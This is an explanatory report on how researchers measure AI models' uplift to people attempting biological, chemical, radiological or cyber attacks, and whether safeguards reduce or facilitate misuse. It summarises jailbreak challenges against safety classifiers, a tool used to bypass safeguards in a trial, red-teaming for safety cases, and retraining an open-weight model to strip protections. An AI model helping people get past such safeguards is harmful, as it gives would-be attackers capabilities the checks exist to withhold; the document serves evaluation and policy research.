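Researchers can't run experiments on real attacks, so they give volunteers tasks that resemble parts of an attack and measure how much better they do with an AI system than without one. They call this difference uplift. Most of these trials compare a group that has language models and the internet with a group that has only the internet. This measures what the models add to what people could already do, but measuring the effect of safeguards would require comparing the same model with and without them.

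### The first trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2024 trials that found little uplift from language models. The research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet, and others using only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability. OpenAI ran a similar trial with 50 experts and 50 students, comparing GPT-4 and the web with the web alone. Any uplift was mild and was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

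Those results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's trial used models from summer 2023, and its 15 teams were too few to detect anything but a large effect.

### Novices answering difficult questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. Novices were given hard biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition they could consult several leading models and compare the answers, and in the other they had only the internet, without AI search summaries.

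The study had two cohorts. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the longer coding tasks, each person working in only one condition.

Participants' accuracy was about 5 per cent without language models and just over 17 per cent with them, roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper reports that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. On one virology test, novices with models scored 27.7 per cent, novices without them 5.1 per cent and experts without AI 22.2 per cent.

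The gain did not appear on a long virology task, where the two groups did about equally well, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method. The study also has some weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave "no indication of difficulty" in getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of AI in biology. The figure can't support that conclusion by itself. It is based on what participants wrote, and someone who didn't mention a refusal may still have received a less useful answer. No group used the same models without safeguards for comparison. If such a group had scored 30 per cent instead of 17, the safeguards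 would have prevented much of the uplift even though few participants reported difficulty. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a biology student might ask, so a filter that allowed them was not necessarily failing.

### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests leave out most of the practical work of making a weapon. Epoch AI, a research organisation, judged that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, largely because they revealed little either way. It thought trials of physical work were probably needed. METR (2026) describes the same gap. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work.

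Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions on five tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

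The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Far fewer people managed it than anyone had expected:

| Completed the central tasks | Internet only | Language models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent five people and four, so the difference is not statistically meaningful. The group with language models did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet-only group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the language-model group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

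After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Language models may therefore have helped people moderately or hindered them slightly, but they probably did not triple the success rate.

The trial is less informative about the central tasks as a whole because so few people finished them. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is not good evidence that there was no difference.

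### Why the two results differ

Better models can't explain the larger effect that Zhang and colleagues found, because the two trials used many of the same ones. Stronger safeguards in the laboratory trial can't explain it either, because the models there ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues don't describe those models as helpful-only, however, so the models may still have refused some requests.

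The written and laboratory results most likely differ because they involved different kinds of work. In the written tests, novices received precise questions that they could pass straight to a model. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, which suggests that much of the uplift came from copying good answers. In the laboratory, a participant whose cells were dying had to notice the problem, work out what to ask, judge the answer and carry it out by hand.

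Hong and colleagues found several signs that these practical demands mattered. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. The models also made frequent mistakes in a task involving genetic sequences, and novices have trouble noticing such mistakes. Over the eight weeks, people with language models came to think the models less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that lacking them was a disadvantage.

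Some of the gap may close as people learn to use AI. Four in ten participants in the AI group in the laboratory study never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, though those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. The models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, which suggests that the laboratory result is already out of date.

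The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two to an argument about catastrophic misuse, because an attacker has to make the weapon, not just answer questions about it. But it also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Neither trial estimates how likely a real attack would be to succeed.

### Trials by AI developers

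Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial of planning, with 527 participants and an unreleased model. Most participants had taken a relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. One group used the model to plan a fictional attack, and another used an ordinary search engine. A third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

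The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. Uplift met that standard for plans for radiological attacks, but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. Yet for all four kinds of weapon, the experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in between 19 and 69 per cent of the plans they assessed. A test of the model's answers alone would have raised concern about all four, but the comparison with a search engine found material uplift only for radiological attacks, because good instruction adds little when people can plan about as well without it.

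In 2025, Anthropic tested how much Claude 4 without safeguards helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan, with either basic internet resources alone or those resources and Claude. Gupta and colleagues report that participants' scores were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with Sonnet 4. These ratios indicate what someone might gain by stealing the model's weights or by bypassing every safeguard without losing any quality in the answers, not what an ordinary subscriber would gain. The institute listed no such trial by six other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

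Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of whether an early version of the company's Beam model would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a competitor's existing model, Kimi K3, would. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift. The company acknowledges that the sample was small and that one participant's result was far from the rest, so the evidence for this conclusion is thin. Comparing two models can show which helps more, but showing that neither helps requires a group without either model or a separate judgement of the plans.

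Researchers have begun to run similar trials for cyberattacks. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 people attempted security challenges, half with AI tools and half without. Developers also test models' hacking ability without human participants. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of the company's cybersecurity tests. Such a test compares two generations of a model, so it can't show whether safeguards helped or harmed.

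Studies of open-weight models need to measure what people can do after removing the safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes an attempt to do this by retraining OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. This gives an idea of how much releasing gpt-oss could add to a skilled attacker's abilities, but the study involved no volunteers, and the public could use o3 only with safeguards.

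Few developers of open-weight models test them this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and proposed four approaches to testing suited to models that anyone can alter. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

### Developers' reports of real misuse

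AI companies also publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models. Unlike trials, these accounts cover real misusers pursuing their own aims. Most of the cases in OpenAI's 2026 reports concern influence campaigns, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that produced social media posts and used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. The accounts' operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, and had it remove hyperlinks and format data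 for worksheets.

These cases show that people used the model for harmful purposes before OpenAI stopped them, so the safeguards failed to prevent some misuse. The cases don't show how much the model contributed. A campaign that couldn't use ChatGPT to tidy its worksheets could have used a spreadsheet, and one that needed posts could have hired writers or used another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) acknowledges that people who misuse AI typically combine it with websites and social media accounts, and that some use several AI models at different stages.

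The reports sometimes record refusals too. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. A refusal is some evidence that a safeguard hindered the user, but it prevents misuse only if the user gives up or ends up with a worse plan.

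OpenAI chooses which of the cases it has detected to publish. A careful operator may never appear in a report, and OpenAI can't detect someone running an open-weight model on their own computer. The company also has reasons to publish cases that make its investigators look effective, though doing so means admitting some misuse of its product.

The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of actual misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 campaigns use a company's model in one year, and the company finds and reports 10. It then improves its monitoring, which scares some operators away, and the next year it finds and reports 40 of the remaining 80. Reported misuse has quadrupled, although actual misuse has fallen by a fifth. Someone who compared only the reports might conclude that the improved monitoring had facilitated misuse.

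### The same model with and without safeguards

A few studies test what happens when safeguards change and the underlying model stays the same or nearly so. The simplest count refusals. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tested extra filters on top of commercial models used as biology assistants. Two of the six combinations of model and filter blocked risky questions more often than harmless ones while staying within a limit on how many legitimate questions they blocked. But both used Claude Opus, whose own refusals accounted for the result. Adding the filters left the gap between the two blocking rates unchanged in one case and narrowed it by 4.3 percentage points in the other. Mahato does not claim that any of the safeguards reduced biological risk, because the tests did not measure what people could do with the answers.

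Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get past an early set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past them on the first question, four succeeded on all eight, after about 50 hours of work on average. Their answers averaged 4.8 points for detail across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for answers from a helpful-only model. Part of that gap arose because participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

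After Amazon's trial found uplift for radiological attacks, the company trained the model against the problem and updated its filters. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded their thresholds. They give no figures for the second round, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Two trials by Anthropic come closest to the comparison needed to show that safety techniques facilitate misuse, because each had a group using a model with safeguards, a group using one without them and a group with no model. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, participants answered harmful biological questions. Compared with people who had only internet search, those using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time, while those using it with safeguards showed no change on either measure. The model card gives no figures. Gupta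 and colleagues put the number of participants at 30 and list the trial as finding no significant uplift.

The second trial, in the May 2025 safeguards report, was a harder test because Anthropic deliberately let the safeguards fail. The company divided 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that used a known method to bypass the safeguards.

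The helpful-only group did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the bypassed safeguards did about as well as the group with no model, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of early technical problems. Anthropic's explanation is that this method of bypassing the safeguards also made the model's answers much worse. If so, the safeguards failed to stop people from getting answers they were supposed to block, but still removed most of the help the model would have given.

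With eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the safeguarded group and the internet-only group. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, does not name the model and warns against assuming that every bypass has the same effect. A bypass that did not reduce the quality of answers would presumably have brought the third group's results closer to the second's.

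Both trials are evidence against the idea that safeguards directly make a model more useful to people who misuse it, because the safeguarded group did not do better than the group without safeguards in either trial. But Anthropic recruited the participants and assigned them the task, which fixed the number of attempts, so the trials could not detect whether safeguards attract more misusers. They also could not detect whether safeguards hinder defenders or lead a company to release a stronger model. Neither trial included a raw model, so they did not test the argument about obedience.

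## What evidence would establish facilitation

A single trial could test the effects of both refusals and obedience by adding a group with a raw model to the three groups in Anthropic's trials. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to one group with only the internet or to one of three groups that also had either a raw model, a helpful-only model or a safeguarded model. Everyone would do the same harmless task, which would need much the same skills as a dangerous one. Hong and colleagues' volunteers, for instance, tried to produce a laboratory virus that makes cells glow green. The helpful-only and safeguarded models would both be made from the raw model, so any difference in results among the groups with models would come from the later training and filters.

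### What the four groups would show

The table uses the invented success rates from earlier: 1.0 per cent with the internet only, 1.5 with the raw model, 4.0 with the helpful-only model and 3.0 with the safeguarded model. The last column gives how many people each group would need for the trial to detect the difference reliably.

| Comparison | What it measures | Difference (percentage points) | People per group |
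|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded with helpful-only | Effect of refusals and filters | −1.0 | 5,300 |
| Helpful-only with raw | Effect of obedience | +2.5 | 670 |
| Safeguarded with raw | Net effect of the whole training | +1.5 | 1,530 |
| Safeguarded with internet only | Uplift | +2.0 | 770 |

Results like these would support the claim that the training as a whole facilitates misuse. Supporting the claim that refusals themselves help misusers would require the safeguarded group to do better than the helpful-only group, which did not happen in either of Anthropic's trials.

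If the safeguarded group succeeded no more often than the raw-model group, the claim about the training as a whole would be false for this task and these users, even if the helpful-only model was far more useful than the raw one. But the trial would need to be large enough to rule out a difference that matters. With 5,300 people in each group and a success rate of 1.5 per cent in both, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to +0.5 percentage points, so the true success rate with the safeguarded model could still be almost a third higher than with the raw one.

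Safeguards are hard to test with harmless tasks because they aren't designed to block such tasks. The developer would have to make a special version of the model, trained to refuse the harmless topic and equipped with filters that block it. The trial would then test substitute safeguards, which might be weaker or stronger than the real ones.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to let participants switch to other models. Blocking other models makes the comparison cleaner but exaggerates the effect of refusals, since a real misuser can try another chatbot. Blocking is also hard to enforce. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the laptops and network they provided, yet four of the 76 people in the internet-only group later reported using such tools occasionally.

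Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run trials of this kind and found several other problems. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. Participants know whether they have an AI system, and their expectations may affect how well they do. The developer may also change the model during the trial. One interviewee had noticed "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" while planning a study. In a trial of safeguards, such a change would alter what the researchers were measuring, so the developer would have to keep one version available throughout.

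In the raw-model group, participants used to chatbots may do badly because nobody has shown them how to use a raw model. An attacker with months to spare could learn, so giving participants some training beforehand would make the comparison fairer. The trial would still not cover an attacker who trains the raw model to follow instructions.

### The number of people needed

The effect of refusals is the hardest to measure because 3 per cent and 4 per cent are so close. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of finding one that isn't there. With those conventions, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

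*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. For 3 and 4 per cent, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0384) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

Four groups of that size would need about 21,200 people. If each person had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, as Hong and colleagues' participants did, the trial would take 3.3 million participant-hours. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000.

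*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter standard for new causal claims, with a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Each group would then need about 9,000 people.

A study of an easier task would need far fewer people. If the success rates were 30 and 40 per cent, about 350 people in each group would be enough. But the result might not apply to building a weapon, because a filter that makes little difference to an easy task might make a large difference to a hard one.

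Researchers can also count the steps that people complete on the way to the final goal. This is useful even if hardly anyone finishes, but a group can make more progress without succeeding more often. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the group with language models was ahead at every step except the last one in a task that involved assembling DNA.

Researchers can also measure how long people take. In the same trial, people with language models grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Time saved makes misuse more likely only if some attackers would otherwise have given up, run out of money or been caught.

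Expert grading gives every participant a score, including those who would have failed. In Amazon's trial of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical experts and two experts on terrorist or criminal operations rate each plan, and brought in another expert when the ratings differed widely. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict which would have worked.

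Some designs need fewer people because they compare each person with themselves. Gupta and colleagues did this with the group that used the model to revise its plans on the second day. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day. A trial of facilitation would need a group that spent the extra day without any new help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical tests make little sense for such studies and recommends describing in detail how AI changes what people do. Such a description could show that people give up after a refusal or trust wrong answers, but it can't establish whether misuse is higher or lower overall, which is what a claim of facilitation is about. A small trial can still be worth running if the researchers follow the advice in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025),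 a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, and report what the trial was too small to detect.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Neither Anthropic's trials nor even a trial with 21,200 people could show whether a safeguard led a company to release the model, made other people careless or helped a government control its citizens. To find out, researchers would have to study what companies, users and governments do.

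The best evidence on whether a safeguard led a company to release a model would be a decision that the company recorded before the safeguard was ready. If executives wrote in March that they would release a model in June with or without a new filter, the filter probably did not cause the release. Gupta and colleagues provide part of such a record. They report that Amazon retested its improved safeguards before releasing the model more widely, but not what it would have done if the second test had gone badly.

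If a company releases a model soon after finishing a safeguard, the timing alone doesn't show that the safeguard led to the release. The company may have finished both at about the same time, or hurried both because a rival was about to launch. An explanation published with the model is also weak evidence, because executives may write it with regulators in mind. It would be more convincing if several executives had separately estimated how likely they were to release the model without the safeguard, before they knew how well it worked.

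Companies often stagger the release of a feature, introducing it in some places before others, which allows researchers to compare trends. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this method on Change.org, a petition website that gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. A developer could introduce a filter in the same way. If misuse fell from 50 cases a month to 40 in the countries with the filter, and from 50 to 45 in those still waiting for it, the filter's estimated effect would be five fewer cases a month.

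The estimate assumes that, without the filter, misuse would have followed the same trend in every country. It will be wrong if the company introduces the filter first in the countries where misuse is rising fastest, or if misusers disguise their location. The filter may also reveal cases that nobody would have noticed otherwise, so outsiders should measure misuse without relying on it. Researchers could use the same method to test for false confidence, by checking whether the company's reviewers spend less time on each suspicious account once the filter is in place.

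A safeguard may simply send people to other services. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines a similar case, the closure in May 2025 of MrDeepfakes, a large website for fake sexual images of real people. It compares posts of and requests for such images on three other sites with an estimate of what would have happened without the closure, based on activity in other categories of pornography on the same sites. Both rose above the estimate, and the increase lasted.

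The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against such images, so the study can't separate the effects of the two events. On one site, activity had started to rise before either event. Better image generators could also have increased the number of fakes without affecting other pornography. And an increase on other sites is not necessarily an increase overall, because we have to subtract the posts that MrDeepfakes would have hosted. A study of people who leave a chatbot after a refusal would likewise need to count misuse on both the old service and the new one. If the total stayed the same, the safeguard would have moved misuse without facilitating it.

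Incident investigators usually ask how a person got help from a model. To learn about facilitation, they would also have to ask what that person would otherwise have done, including which other models the person had, whether they had already tried them, whether they chose this one because it was more capable, and whether they would have gone ahead without it. Chat logs and search histories from before the attack are better evidence than answers given afterwards, since a defendant may want to blame the chatbot and a developer may want to show that it added nothing. The people whom investigators catch may also be less careful than those who escape. Good investigations could yield an estimate of how replaceable a model was in known cases, but they would provide little evidence about the people a safeguard had deterred.

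**Use by governments.** Researchers can't randomly assign safety methods to governments, but they could test part of the argument about manipulation. Volunteers could ask about an unfamiliar political dispute, using either a chatbot with a keyword filter or one trained to give slanted answers. If the trained chatbot changed more minds, that would support the claim that alignment methods offer a means of manipulation that cruder tools don't. The experiment wouldn't show what a government would have done without those methods. Evidence of that would have to come from leaked plans, purchasing records and former officials, all of which overrepresent cases that somebody wanted to expose.

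### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case could provide the common framework that these kinds of evidence need. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its argument is that safeguards make misuse take longer, and that many people will give up if it takes too long.

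1. Experts write a set of harmful requests like those an attacker would make. A red team tries to get the safeguarded model to answer them, and the developer records how many useful answers each member has obtained after a given time. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it is as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer.
2. The developer adds time for safeguards that it tests separately, such as the time needed to replace a banned account.
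3. Experts estimate how many novices make a serious attempt each year, how long they are willing to spend, how much damage a success does, and how likely someone is to succeed after a given time without the assistant. Tests of the helpful-only model provide a second estimate of the chance of success.
4. The developer adds the time spent getting past the safeguards to the time an attempt takes with the helpful-only model. This gives the chance of success with the safeguarded model.

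The risk in each situation is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant, so they measure it in expected damage rather than task performance.

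The invented figures fit this model. Suppose 100 novices try each year, and those who finish the work have a one in ten chance of success. With a helpful-only AI model, the work takes 30 days and 40 novices persist long enough to finish, so the expected number of successes is 4.0 a year. With a safeguarded AI model, it takes 50 days and 30 finish, which gives 3.0 successes. With no AI model, it takes 200 days and 10 finish, which gives 1.0. The safeguarded model therefore provides an uplift of 2.0 successes a year over no model, and the safeguard prevents 1.0 because ten more people give up than with the helpful-only model.

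The developer keeps testing after release, because new ways past the safeguards may spread, and commits to correcting the problem within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed a set limit. In one simulation, Clymer and colleagues assumed that a method of defeating all the safeguards suddenly became public. The risk took three months to reach the limit, because attacks took time to complete, so a correction within a month would come in time. That result depends on the figures they chose, and they call the model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

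### Adding facilitation to the safety case

In Clymer and colleagues' model, a safeguard can't facilitate misuse because they assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which safeguards can only increase. To count facilitation, a developer would have to relax both assumptions and include the release decision.

Let *p* be the chance of releasing the model without the safeguard and *q* the chance of releasing it with the safeguard, as before. The change in expected misuse caused by the safeguard is

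*q*(*R*_safeguarded − *R*_none) − *p*(*R*_helpful-only − *R*_none) + *X*

where *X* is any extra misuse that the safeguard causes elsewhere, for example by making people careless or hindering defenders. A positive total means that the safeguard facilitates misuse. With the invented figures, and a developer that would certainly release the safeguarded model and had an 80 per cent chance of releasing the helpful-only one, the first two terms come to 2.0 − 2.4, or −0.4. The safeguard therefore reduces misuse unless *X* is more than 0.4 crimes a year.

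Trials and red teams can help estimate the risks with each kind of model. Records of release decisions provide evidence about *p* and *q*, while staggered changes and movement between services provide evidence about *X*. The number of attempts can also differ between the situations. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) treats attempts, the chance of success and damage as separate quantities, starting from a baseline with little or no AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar approach to cyberattacks and separates increases in effectiveness, in the number of attacks and in the choice of targets.

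A safety case also uses cautious estimates, which are less suitable for measuring facilitation. Clymer and colleagues want figures that are more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it, which makes sense when the developer only has to show that the risk is below a limit. But suppose the cautious estimates are 5 crimes a year with a safeguard and 4 without it. The true figures could still be 3 and 4, in which case the safeguard reduces crime. A claim of facilitation depends on the difference between two risks, so it needs the best available estimate of each, with the uncertainty stated.

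### From frequent misuse to rare catastrophes

Common kinds of misuse are much easier to study. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected 2 million public conversations with Grok on the social network X over five weeks in early 2026. They analysed about 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image, and roughly 3 per cent of these led to a sexualised image of a real person without that person's consent. In a sample this large, researchers could probably detect a change in safeguards that raised the rate from 3 to 4 per cent, though they would have to allow for users who had many conversations each.

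Counting incidents cannot show whether a safeguard has made catastrophic misuse more likely, because catastrophes are too rare. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year, there is about a 90 per cent chance of none in ten years. If a safeguard doubled the risk to 2 per cent a year, the chance of none would still be about 82 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about the safeguard's effect.

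Researchers also cannot assume that a safeguard is equally effective against image abuse and weapons attacks. Suppose a filter stops a quarter of requests for abusive images and a quarter of requests about weapons. An attacker who needs ten answers about weapons, each with a separate 75 per cent chance of getting through, will obtain all ten only about 6 per cent of the time. But if anyone who gets the first answer can get the rest in the same way, the chance of obtaining all ten is 75 per cent. Someone who wants an abusive image may also be more likely to give up after one refusal than a committed terrorist.

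A better approach is to estimate each stage of a catastrophic attack separately and test as many stages as possible with harmless tasks. History can provide a rough check, and Gupta and colleagues set some of their thresholds by looking at how often known attempts to use such weapons had succeeded. Some stages will still depend on expert judgement, which also needs checking because the forecasts for Hong and colleagues' trial were too high.

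### Who should have to prove what

The evidence will be incomplete for years, so much depends on who has to provide it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024) that developers should make the case that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This is a sensible rule for releases because the developer has the helpful-only model and the usage logs, and earns the income while others bear much of the harm. A developer that gives a safeguard as its reason for releasing a model should have to compare the safeguarded release with no release. Showing that the safeguarded model is safer than a helpful-only one would not be enough.

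Anyone who wants a developer to remove a safeguard from a model already on sale should have to show that the safeguard does more harm than good. Refusals probably reduce misuse directly, so removing them carries a known risk. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that removing a useful safeguard would add one crime a year, while keeping a harmful one would add 0.5. Removing a safeguard would then make sense only if the probability that it was harmful exceeded two thirds.

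Critics can't establish that a safety technique facilitated misuse if the developer withholds the evidence. A developer that relies on safeguards should therefore have to give independent researchers secure access to its helpful-only and raw models, its records of refusals and the documents behind its release decisions.
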